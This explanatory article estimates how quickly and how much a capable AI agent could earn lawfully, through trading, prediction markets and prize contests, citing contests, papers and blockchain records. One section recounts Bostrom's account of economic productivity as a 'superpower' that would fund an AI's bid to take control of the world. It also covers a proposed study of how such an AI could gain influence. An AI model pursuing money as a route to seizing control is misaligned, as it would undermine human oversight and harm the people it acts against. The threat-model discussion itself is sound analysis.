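# How Fast and How Much a Highly Capable AI Agent Could Earn

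## The question and how earnings are measured

An AI agent is software that uses an artificial-intelligence model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as writing code, sending email or placing orders, with little or no human direction. In principle, a good enough agent could do almost any job that people do on a computer, from trading securities to selling software. Economists, AI researchers and company founders have tried to estimate what such a system would be worth. The question here is how quickly it could earn money lawfully, and how much it could earn in total.

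A capable agent is an AI system that matches or beats the best people at any job they do through a computer, acts without step-by-step supervision, and runs in as many copies as its owner's computers can support. The same system must therefore match both the best options trader and the best patent lawyer. It can't do physical work, so it must hire people for that. It starts with only the money, customers, licences and reputation its owner supplies.

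Published estimates often concern a stronger system than an agent confined to a computer. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft essay by an economist who has worked at OpenAI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is likewise about a technology that can replace workers in all labour, including physical work. A forecast for such a system includes work like construction and nursing, so it overstates what an agent confined to a computer could earn.

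An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot own a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so the money it earns goes to the person or company that runs it. "The agent earned $1,000" is shorthand for "its owner received $1,000". Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial in which the lab gave its agent a checking account with $250 in it and a virtual payment card with another $100. Ownership is slightly less clear with cryptocurrency, because software can control the keys to a wallet with no bank involved, but controlling the keys does not make the software the owner of the funds.

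### One agent, many copies, many rivals

Estimates of what AI could earn tend to mix three situations in which earnings would be very different. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for a careful translation of a contract, and the computing for the job costs a capable agent $5.

A single agent competing with human translators, however good, does not change the going rate. Clients still expect to pay $1,000 because human translators charge that much, and the owner keeps $995 a job. Human earnings are a reasonable guide to this case if they include those of well-paid people who work online, as well as freelancers. Cunningham used to argue, while at OpenAI, that demand for online labour measures what artificial labour is worth, and that this demand did not look enormous because the work firms send overseas is a small share of the economy. He now attributes the limited demand to the quality of the labour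 on offer, since many people do their jobs over the internet and earn a great deal. A capable agent could compete for those jobs too, so the freelance market alone gives too low a figure.

If the same owner runs a thousand copies, income rises almost a thousandfold at first, until the copies run out of contracts at $1,000 and the owner has to cut the price to find more work. Running more copies doesn't multiply the income from some jobs. *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents all worked on one answer, which a buyer would pay for only once.

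A standard economic model gives a feel for how fast the price of labour falls as copies multiply. Cunningham uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, with two thirds of income going to labour:

> output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Here A stands for the state of technology. If A and capital stay fixed while labour doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59% (Cunningham's draft says one third, which looks like a mistake). The wage is proportional to output divided by labour, so it falls by about 21%. Cunningham starts from 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of top-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, and has them double every year. He also expects capital to grow alongside them, which would soften the fall in wages. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, arguing that wages could drop below what a person needs to live on if production depends on scarce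 inputs that investment cannot quickly expand. Both analyses describe a whole economy, so neither gives the income of a particular owner. An owner with no rivals could stop adding copies once the extra ones lowered the price too far.

Rival owners don't have that option. If a hundred companies run equally capable agents, a company that charges $1,000 for the translation loses the client to one that charges $900. The price falls towards the $5 that the computing costs, and clients get nearly all of the benefit.

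It is less clear than the example suggests how far and how fast this would go. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes two principles that have long historical records but conflict when applied to AI. The first is that labour keeps its value as the number of workers grows, because people find new productive things for them to do. The second is that a manufactured product gets cheap as demand for it grows, because makers expand production and learn to make it more efficiently. AI labour is both labour and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that it stays valuable and the second that it doesn't.

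Multiplying one agent's earnings in today's market by a million does not estimate what a million copies would earn. Even if agents would earn little once rivals have them too, the first capable agent could earn more, because its owner might have months in the market before anyone else has an equally capable one.

### Three quantities and an equation

Three quantities describe how an activity pays. The time to first payment runs from the start of the activity to the moment when money arrives. The growth rate is the speed at which income rises after that. The ceiling is the most that the activity can pay one earner in a year, however skilled the earner is. As a simplified formula, for every month t from the month of first payment s onwards:

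> income in month t = the smaller of r × (1 + g)^(t − s) and K / 12

where r is the income in month s, g is the monthly growth rate and K is the ceiling. Before month s, income is zero. Real businesses are lumpier than this, but the formula is enough to show how the quantities interact.

All of that concerns revenue, and revenue can mislead badly when an agent burns a lot of computing or fails often. What the owner actually gains is:

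> net earnings = revenue − (computing + capital + fees + failed attempts)

Computing is the cost of running the model. Capital is the cost of the money tied up in the activity, meaning interest on a loan or the return the owner's own money would have earned elsewhere. Getting the stake back does not count as revenue. Fees go to businesses such as exchanges, app stores and payment processors. The cost of failed attempts is everything spent on jobs, contests and products that paid nothing. It is the easiest cost to forget because people mostly write about their successes. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers its running costs.

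In a hypothetical case, a capable agent can edit documents for clients or build a subscription app, and either one costs $1,000 a month to run. Editing brings in $6,000 a month starting on the third day, but this doesn't grow because there are no more clients to find. The app brings in nothing for four months and $500 in the fifth, and then its revenue doubles every month until it reaches $200,000 a month.

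| | Editing | App |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First payment | day 3 | month 5 |
| Monthly growth after that | none | 100% |
| Ceiling, per year | $72,000 | $2.4 million |
| Net earnings after 6 months | $30,000 | −$4,500 |
| Net earnings after 12 months | $60,000 | $115,500 |
| Net earnings after 24 months | $120,000 | about $2.43 million |

Editing brings in its first payment sooner, but earnings from the app grow far faster and have a far higher ceiling. The better choice depends on whether someone needs money this week or wants the largest total in two years. The two activities also combine well, because editing earns enough in its first month to cover the app's cumulative loss, which never exceeds $4,500.

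If nine apps in ten never get a paying user, and the agent drops each of these after a year, the nine failures cost $108,000 in total. The ten apps together then have net earnings of $7,500 after twelve months, or $750 each, which is a tiny fraction of what editing pays. After twenty-four months the average is about $232,000 per app, well above editing. A 90% failure rate therefore reverses the ranking at one year but not at two, so a claim that one activity pays better means little unless it specifies a date and a failure rate.

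### Where the question came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave money-making a place in the theory of AI risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for a reading group on the book. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. The last is on the list as a source of funds for the other plans. His threshold is also far above the one for a capable agent. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, whereas a capable agent need only equal the best individual at each job. (Critics have doubted that intelligence converts into power so readily.)

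One participant in the reading group made an early, informal guess at the limit on what an AI could earn by trading. They thought trading might bring in some billions of dollars, and that the AI would have to buy and run companies to earn more. Bostrom's chapter on superpowers mostly imagines a single system pulling ahead of everyone else. He discusses worlds with several competing powers in a separate chapter, which the reading group covers in *Superintelligence 17* as multipolar scenarios.

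Shortly before the book came out, Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* proposed a research project much closer to the present question. The researcher would compile concrete mechanisms by which an AI "able to outperform humans in any cognitive economic role" might gain influence over world affairs. They would collect ideas from online discussions, specialists and fiction, check whether each was plausible, and work out the details. Grace and Muehlhauser wanted specifics because people can guard against a particular route more easily than against a general worry, and take a risk more seriously when they can picture it. The AI they imagined is close to a capable agent, but their subject is influence of every kind. Lawful income is one route to influence, and it can be measured in money.

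Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing AI by whether it can make money. He wanted this to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In his "modern Turing test", as Fortune (2023) described it, an AI receives $100,000 in seed money and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, writing an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. *The Coming Wave*, by Bhaskar and Suleyman, gives a shorter version, in which an AI passes if it can "go make a million dollars on the internet on its own". They call a system that can do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between today's AI and AGI, and they expected it within two to five years. In a later interview, printed in the Metatrends newsletter in *Turn $100K into $1M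 autonomously*, Suleyman spoke of a tenfold return on investment.

These wordings measure different things. If the million is sales, a shop that keeps 20 cents of each dollar has net earnings of $200,000. If it is the final bank balance, the gain is $900,000 before computing costs. The tenfold-return version has a bigger flaw, because an agent could pass by gambling. It could stake the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million one time in ten. It would then pass in 10% of runs with expected net earnings of zero, and an owner with a thousand such agents could point to about a hundred winners. Fortune's account requires the agent to design and sell a product, which rules out such a bet, though a single success could still be luck.

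Even an honest pass would establish only one point on the earnings curve. Tenfold growth in six months is about 47% a month, and passing wouldn't show whether the agent could keep up that pace for another six months. The test also starts the agent with $100,000, and an agent with $350 may find it harder to reach that sum than to multiply it by ten.

Metatrends argues that an AI has already passed. Its example is Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and the value of its wallet rose above $1 million. This is weak evidence because the starting money was a gift, the million is a market valuation at a moment of excitement, and selling a large holding of a small coin pushes its price down. The newsletter also gives no count of the agents that tried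 something similar and made nothing.

### Today's agents

As of October 2026, people disagree about how close the best systems are to a capable agent. OpenAI says that the world has entered an "AGI era", but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questions whether its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has demonstrated general intelligence. The Navier–Stokes result would match the work of the best mathematicians if it holds up, but it had not yet been verified when Puri reported it on 9 September. Running a business has gone much less well. When Bottleneck Labs put an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in charge of a live iPhone app for 24 hours, it made some sound changes to the code, spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and brought in no new revenue.

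## Trading and betting

Trading has the shortest time to first payment of any activity and, for as long as the growth lasts, the fastest growth. Bottleneck Labs' agent spent much of its day looking for customers, but a trader doesn't need to, because an exchange matches each order with someone willing to take the other side. Once its owner has opened and funded an account, which identity checks can delay, a capable agent could buy a share, sell it a minute later and book its first profit. It could then reinvest that profit in larger trades, whereas a freelance editor who earns $6,000 this month can't turn the money into more editing work next month.

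Earning money by trading or betting depends on having an edge, which is the expected profit per dollar traded or bet, before counting the trader's own effect on prices. An agent that trades at random has no edge and slowly loses its stake to fees.

### How fast a stake can grow

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 55% of the time. Staking everything on every round gives the highest average result, but almost everyone who does it goes broke. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction that makes money grow fastest in the long run, which here is 10% of whatever the gambler has at the time. The money then grows by about 0.5% a bet and doubles after about 140 bets. If the gambler stakes 20% each time instead, the money doesn't grow in the long run.

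The version for trading uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's yearly return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the yearly volatility of that return. Suppose a strategy returns μ a year above the risk-free rate with volatility σ, and the trader puts f dollars into it for every dollar owned. Above the risk-free rate, the money then grows at

> long-run growth rate = f × μ − f² × σ² / 2

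The second term is there because a loss does more damage than an equal gain repairs: a stake that falls by 50% has to rise by 100% to recover. The best f is μ / σ², and the growth rate is then half the squared Sharpe ratio. With continuous compounding, that gives these figures:

| Sharpe ratio | Money multiplies each year by | Time from $10,000 to $10 million | Time to tell the edge from luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
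| 1 | 1.65 | 14 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 90 | 18 months | 5 months |

The last column shows how long it takes for the expected average return to be two standard errors above zero, a common test of statistical significance. For comparison, the US stock market's long-run ratio is around 0.4. Suleyman's modern Turing test, read as a tenfold return in six months, would require a ratio slightly above 3.

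These growth rates rest on assumptions that no real trader fully meets. One is unlimited borrowing at the risk-free rate. A strategy that earns 10% a year with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 1, and a trader following the Kelly rule would hold $10 of it for every $1 owned. Few lenders would lend the other $9 on those terms. The trader must also tolerate deep losses, because following the rule exactly carries a 50% chance of losing half the original stake at some point. Many traders bet half as much, which keeps three quarters of the growth rate and cuts that chance to about 12%.

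The most important assumption is that the trader knows the size of its edge. An agent that believes its edge is twice as large as it is will bet twice the right amount, which reduces its long-run growth above the risk-free rate to zero. If it overestimates by more than that, it loses money even though its edge is real.

The returns on a small stake also have to cover the agent's running costs. If computing costs $1,000 a month, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 3 breaks even on a stake of about $2,200, and one with a ratio of 1 needs about $23,500. The $350 that Bottleneck Labs gave its agent would not have been enough for either.

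### Market impact and the cube of the edge

At a Sharpe ratio of 3, $10,000 would become $7.3 billion in three years and about $660 billion in four. Growth would stop well before that, because large orders move prices, an effect called market impact. Only a limited number of shares are for sale at the current price, so a buyer who wants more must pay slightly more for the rest. Big traders reduce this effect by splitting a large order into small pieces over hours or days, but the pieces still move the price.

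Researchers have found that impact follows a surprisingly simple rule, the square-root law. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of Tokyo Stock Exchange data, writes it in this form:

> price move = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the total amount traded in a day, σ is now the price's daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1. With Y = 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by a tenth of its usual daily movement.

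The evidence for the square-root law is good within limits. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found it in trades of European stock-index futures, across order sizes that differ by a factor of 10,000, with Y typically close to 0.5. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) also gives a Y of about 0.5 for US stocks, but limits the law to orders that make up a fairly small share of the volume and are executed neither very fast nor very slowly. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested it on Apple shares over 178 trading days and found a Y of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Those two values are less certain than the shape of the curve, because Vasaikar had to infer from an anonymous record which trades belonged to the same large order.

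The law makes it possible to work out a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can use before market impact consumes its edge. Let e be the edge, and charge the full price move to every dollar traded. This overstates the cost of buying, since the early pieces of an order get better prices than the late ones, but it ignores the cost of selling again. Then

> profit = Q × (e − Y × σ × √(Q / V))

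A larger order earns the edge on more dollars but pays more impact on all of them. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the best order size, and putting that back into the formula gives the most the trader can earn:

> best Q = (4/9) × V × (e / (Y × σ))²
>
> maximum profit = (4/27) × V × e³ / (Y × σ)²

At the most profitable order size, price impact uses up two thirds of the trader's edge. Profit rises with the cube of the edge because a larger edge earns more per dollar traded and supports a larger order. For a stock with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, and with the impact coefficient Y set to 1, an edge of 0.1% supports an order of about $1.1 million and earns about $370 a day. An edge of 1% supports an order of about $111 million and earns about $370,000 a day. If Y is 0.5, both profits are four times as large.

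How much could an agent earn if it were right every time? That depends on how much the world's stock markets trade, and a study of high-speed trading supplies a rough figure. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), used message records from the London Stock Exchange to find races, moments when several firms try to make the same trade almost simultaneously. The typical race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms account for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The paper estimates that these races cost other investors about half a cent for every $100 traded, or around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Together those two estimates imply turnover of about $100 trillion a year, or $400 billion a trading day. (Turnover has grown since, and the profits below would grow in proportion.)

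Now suppose an agent always knows whether each share will rise or fall over the next day. If daily moves follow a normal distribution, the average size of a move is about 0.8 times the daily volatility, so with volatility of 2% the agent's edge is 1.6%. The table extends the example to all of the world's share trading, assuming the same volatility throughout and 250 trading days a year.

| Edge | How often the agent calls the direction correctly | Profit per day in one $1-billion share | Profit per year in all shares |
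| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 53% | $370 | $37 million |
| 1% | 81% | $370,000 | $37 billion |
| 1.6% | 100% | $1.5 million | $150 billion |

These numbers are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published estimate, and the last row applies the impact law well beyond its tested range. The agent would be trading 28% of each day's volume in every share in the world. With Y = 0.5, the formula gives an order larger than the day's total volume, a sign that it no longer applies. Other traders would also notice that the agent never lost and would stop trading with it.

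The $150 billion isn't an absolute ceiling either. The agent could earn more by also trading bonds, currencies and derivatives, or by knowing the size of each price move as well as its direction. By the same formula, yearly profit grows with the square root of how far ahead the agent can predict, so perfect knowledge of the next month would be worth over four times as much as perfect knowledge of the next day. This also helps explain why the speed races pay so little in total, because a firm that can predict only the next few microseconds knows very little about where the price is going. A capable agent could write excellent software for those races, but it would be competing for a share of about $5 billion and would need the same specialised hardware next to the exchange as everyone else.

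### What the best traders earn

No trader has anything close to perfect foresight, so actual earnings are a better guide to what a capable agent could expect. The best-known record belongs to Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), reports that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. A million dollars compounding at that rate for three decades would have become several trillion, but Renaissance held the fund to around $10 billion, paid out the profits and removed its outside investors. The firm evidently thought it couldn't earn 66% a year on much more money. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year.

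Some firms earn more than that by market making. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, offers to buy and sell the same securities all day and earns the small gap between its two prices. According to press reports of figures it gave its lenders, it had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024 and $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. It pays for staff and technology out of that revenue. The business also needs tens of billions of dollars in capital, plus licences and trading relationships around the world, none of which an agent would have at the start, even if it were as good as Jane Street's best traders.

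Most professionals earn far less. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, argued that percentage returns are a poor measure of a fund manager's skill, because a manager who beats the market by 1% on $10 billion makes more money from it than one who beats it by 20% on $10 million. Berk and van Binsbergen multiplied each fund's excess return before fees by its size and found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Differences in skill persisted for as long as ten years, so they weren't only measuring luck. A capable agent matches the best people, not the average, so its ceiling is closer to the billions of Medallion and Jane Street, but the gap between those billions and the average fund's $3.2 million shows how steeply income rises with a better edge.

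*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, 1980) gives the standard explanation for how anyone can earn this much for so long. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody who paid for research could earn the money back, so people would stop doing research and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to pay the people who correct them. For a capable agent, this means that better traders will never push the profit from research to zero while research costs something.

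In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders keep buying information until the extra profit only just covers its cost. As with the contract translation, an agent that does research cheaply keeps the difference only until its rivals have equally capable agents. After that, mispricings need only be large enough to cover the cost of computing. Rivals who find the same mispricing also raise each other's trading costs. *Co-impact* (2018), which used records of institutional investors' orders, found that the square-root law applies to the combined order of everyone trading at once. A fund that buys 1% of the day's volume while others buy another 8% therefore faces the price move of a 9% order, three times what its own order would cause alone.

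### Tests of language models

So far, public tests give little sign that language models have an edge. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the AI research company Nof1. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025, for the first season, to trade six cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news, and chose whether to buy, sell short (bet on a fall), hold or close a position. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader take a position many times larger than their account balance.

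ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances at the close on 3 November:

| Model | Final balance from $10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the six lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the OpenAI model's loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's balance implies. The rankings during the contest barely predicted the result. DeepSeek had $22,300 when Limitless Podcast discussed the contest midway, and one of the hosts opened by saying that AI models can make you rich. By the end, DeepSeek had lost more than half of that balance.

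Much of this comes from betting too much, the mistake the Kelly rule is meant to prevent. In Nof1's published snapshot from 20 October, Claude was up 23%, with about $12,300 in its account and about $91,000 in positions, three quarters of it in bitcoin. Because its positions were more than seven times the size of its account, a 5% fall across its coins would have cost it over a third of its money. A trader with a large and well-established edge might be right to hold that much, but three days of trading could not have shown that Claude had one.

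Nof1 itself rightly warned about the small sample and short duration. The season lasted just over two weeks, and in that time even an excellent trader with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would expect to finish only about 0.65 standard errors above zero, too little to distinguish from luck. The second contest, Season 1.5, had the same problem. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that it started in November 2025 with $320,000 in total. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that an early version of Grok 4.20 won two weeks later with an average gain of 12%, having made money in all four of the season's competitions. The four gains are mildly encouraging, but they all came from the same two weeks, and one model would have come first even if the results were all luck.

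In a longer test with real money, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade in 29 series of markets on subjects from the weather to politics. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. Models that did more research did no better. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could choose among all the markets, though they traded there for only the last month. The fact that all six lost money on Kalshi suggests that they were paying more in fees and bad prices than their forecasts were worth, though the six results aren't independent because the models were trading the same events.

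Some researchers read their own results more favourably. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran several trading agents live on stocks and cryptocurrencies and concluded that such agents can trade profitably, often beating buying and holding. But its results varied widely. One agent lost 38.7% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That difference of about 60 percentage points could mean that the choice of model matters a great deal, but with one share over a short period it could as easily be chance. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared more models, 21 in total, but tested them all over the same short period of 50 trading days.

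A backtest replays past markets, so a researcher can run an agent through several years in an afternoon and repeat the run as often as needed. But a language model may have read about those years during training. To measure how much one model remembers, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 pure guesswork. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. A model like this could earn a very high return in a 2022 backtest without any skill that would help it in future markets.

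News creates a similar problem. Companies often publish results a few minutes after the market closes. If a backtest matches news to prices only by date, the simulated agent can buy at that day's closing price, which was set before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% a trade when headlines were matched by date, but it lost 0.07% when headlines were shown only after their publication time and trades were made at the next opening price.

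Wang's own backtest corrects for the timing of news and runs each market both with real company names and with the names hidden. Six models traded 56 large US stocks through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026, for 91 runs in all. Wang then split each return into the part that came from market exposure (anyone who holds shares gains when the market rises) and the part that came from choosing well, which investors call alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same industry. Removing the news made no measurable difference. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2020 the agents sold during the crash, going from 69% of their money in shares at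 the market's peak to 14% at the bottom, and missed much of the recovery.

This is the most careful of the tests, but it is better evidence about today's ordinary models than about a capable agent. Wang used small and mid-size models, which made decisions once a week from a prepared page of indicators and headlines. The people at Renaissance instead collect unusual data, test thousands of ideas and build their own software, and a capable agent would presumably do the same. Public tests also probably miss the best systems, because a firm whose AI trades profitably has good reason to keep it secret.

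### Prediction markets

Prediction markets look like a better place for an agent to start. They are small, their prices are often wrong, and knowing a lot about an obscure event can help more than a fast connection. Polymarket records its transactions on a public blockchain, so researchers can see what every account earned without relying on traders' own claims.

Most Polymarket accounts earn nothing. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The same study found that 68.8% of users had lost money, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for takers, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept existing offers.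 Those who lost money also traded more at prices below 10 cents or above 90. This fits with *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which found that bets on unlikely outcomes are overpriced, as they are at the racetrack.

The top 1% may not be skilled, since among millions of accounts some will do very well by luck. Akey and colleagues find that traders who did well in one month did only modestly better than others in the next, and they caution that even this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample.

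The records also show roughly how much traders can win. Laurier's *How to Get Polymarket Trade Data* covers 2.68 million wallets (blockchain accounts) from Polymarket's launch in 2020 to April 2026. About 81% gained or lost less than $1,000, 21 made more than $10 million each, and the top 100 made $853 million in total. Some of the big winners used methods that an agent could copy. For 21 days around the 2024 US presidential election, the prices of contracts on all the candidates often added up to slightly more than the $1 that the winning contract would pay. One trader bought complete sets, with one contract on each candidate, for $1 per set, sold the Trump and Harris contracts separately, and made $7.2 million without having to predict the result. This is arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices. DL News reports on a study by Oriol Saguillo and colleagues, which found that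 hundreds of users made almost $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in a year.

A high win rate is weak evidence of skill or profit. A trader who buys contracts at 98 cents will win about 98% of the time with no edge at all, and one loss cancels 49 wins. Laurier describes a wallet that buys outcomes that look settled and waits for the payout. On the contracts it bought above 97 cents, it won 98.2% of the time and made 0.78% on the money it spent, because its average loss was more than nine times its average win. Another wallet made $23.6 million betting on live basketball games. Only 47% of the positions it opened were on the eventual winner, and it made its money by getting out of bad bets quickly. Its apparent win rate of 95% counted only the bets it held to the end.

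A story about a trading bot circulated widely in early 2026. Finbold's *Trading bot turns $313 into $438,000 on Polymarket in a month* (2026) described the bot's account, 0x8dxd, which had won 98% of its bets on whether the prices of cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin would rise or fall over short periods. The bot apparently watched prices on the big cryptocurrency exchanges and bought the winning side on Polymarket before the odds there caught up.

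The account is real, and it did make a lot of money. Struct, a service that compiles Polymarket's transaction records, shows it active from 4 December 2025 to 6 April 2026, with a total profit of $2.38 million and wins in 33,258 of 33,951 markets. The part of the story that nobody has confirmed is the $313. Struct's record shows profits but no deposits, so the owner could have added far more money after the first few days, and the return on the stake is unknown. There is also a question about costs. Struct lists $2.54 million in fees, and if its profit figure leaves those out, the bot lost money overall. (Its panels also disagree about how much the account traded, perhaps because they cover different periods.)

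Even if every part of the story is true, the growth didn't last. Going from $313 to $438,000 in 33 days means growing by about 25% a day, and another 33 days at that pace would have brought the total to over $600 million. Instead the account made about $1.9 million over the next three months, as its average profit rose from about $13,000 a day to about $22,000. The markets it traded were too small to yield more. Dune, a blockchain data company, found that bots in Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute markets trade an average of $6 to $7 at a time, and that more than 6,000 of them compete in the 5-minute markets alone. Polymarket also began charging fees on its short-term cryptocurrency markets in January 2026, which makes small price differences harder to exploit.

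## Prize competitions and bounties

In a prize competition, a sponsor offers a fixed sum for the best answer to a problem, or for the first answer that meets a set standard. In a bug bounty, a software company similarly pays outsiders who privately report security flaws in its products, so that it can fix them before criminals find them. Most contests are free to enter, so an agent with $350 can compete in them even though it can't do much on a stock exchange. It doesn't have to find customers either, because the sponsor has already announced what it wants and what it will pay, but this also means the sponsor decides how much anyone can earn.

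### The value of entering

An entrant's expected income from a contest is

> expected net earnings = (chance of first prize × first prize) + (chance of second prize × second prize) + … − entry costs

For a capable agent, the entry cost is mostly computing. Sakana AI, a Tokyo research company, reported computing costs of about $1,300 for its ALE-Agent, which beat about 800 people in a four-hour contest on the Japanese programming site AtCoder in December 2025. If a contest with a single $50,000 prize cost the same to enter, an agent would break even with a 2.6% chance of winning, and one certain to win would net $48,700.

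An agent can't earn more from a contest than the prize, however good it is. A trader whose edge doubles can earn eight times as much, but a contest winner gets the same prize whatever the margin of victory. Extra copies of the agent don't help within a contest either. Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts many of the largest machine-learning contests, allows each person one account and limits how many entries they can submit a day. Copies can only help by entering other contests, so the most an agent could earn from this kind of work is the total prize money on offer anywhere.

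With enough equally capable rivals, each owner would expect to earn almost nothing. If n identical agents enter the $50,000 contest and each spends $1,300 on computing, each has a 1/n chance of winning and an expected profit of $50,000/n − $1,300. That is $23,700 with two entrants, $3,700 with ten and $16 with 38, when the entrants together spend nearly the whole prize on computing.

### How much money is on offer

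ML Contests, a website that tracks machine-learning competitions, counted more than 400 in 2024, with over $22 million in total prizes. Bug bounties pay much more in total. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, reported payouts of $81 million in the year to June 2025. Microsoft paid $17 million over the same period, and Google paid almost $12 million in 2024.

The American foundation XPRIZE offers far larger single prizes, but most of its money rewards physical work. Its $100 million carbon-removal contest required teams to take carbon dioxide out of the air or the ocean, and its $119 million water contest is about desalination. Its three-year, $5 million contest for useful quantum algorithms is one that an agent could win from a computer.

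| Source | Approximate sum per year |
| --- | --- |
| Machine-learning contests, including Kaggle's | $22 million |
| HackerOne | $81 million |
| Microsoft | $17 million |
| Google | $12 million |
| XPRIZE quantum algorithms | $1.7 million |
| Total | $134 million |

This total is rough because the years don't quite match and it leaves out other bounty platforms, most cryptocurrency bounties and many small contests. The true figure could easily be twice as high. Bounties also have no strict cap. Companies pay for each flaw, so an agent that found far more flaws than people do could beat last year's total until the companies' budgets ran out. But to collect the whole total, an agent would have to win every contest and be the first to report every flaw. Even then, it would earn $134 million, about 2% of the $6.6 billion a year that the Medallion fund's returns imply.

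### Conditions on the money

Advertised prizes can be much larger than what sponsors pay. The ARC Prize, a contest to solve visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, advertised $1 million in 2025. It reserved $700,000 for the first entry to score 85%, and none did. Entries had to run on Kaggle's machines without internet access and with about $50 of computing, and winners had to publish their code. The best entry, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24% at a cost of about 20 cents a puzzle and won $25,000.

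Systems outside the contest did far better. Poetiq, a start-up, scored 54% on a similar set of puzzles with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the previous version of the test, above the 85% threshold. Neither was eligible for the money because both relied on closed models and used far more computing than the rules allowed.

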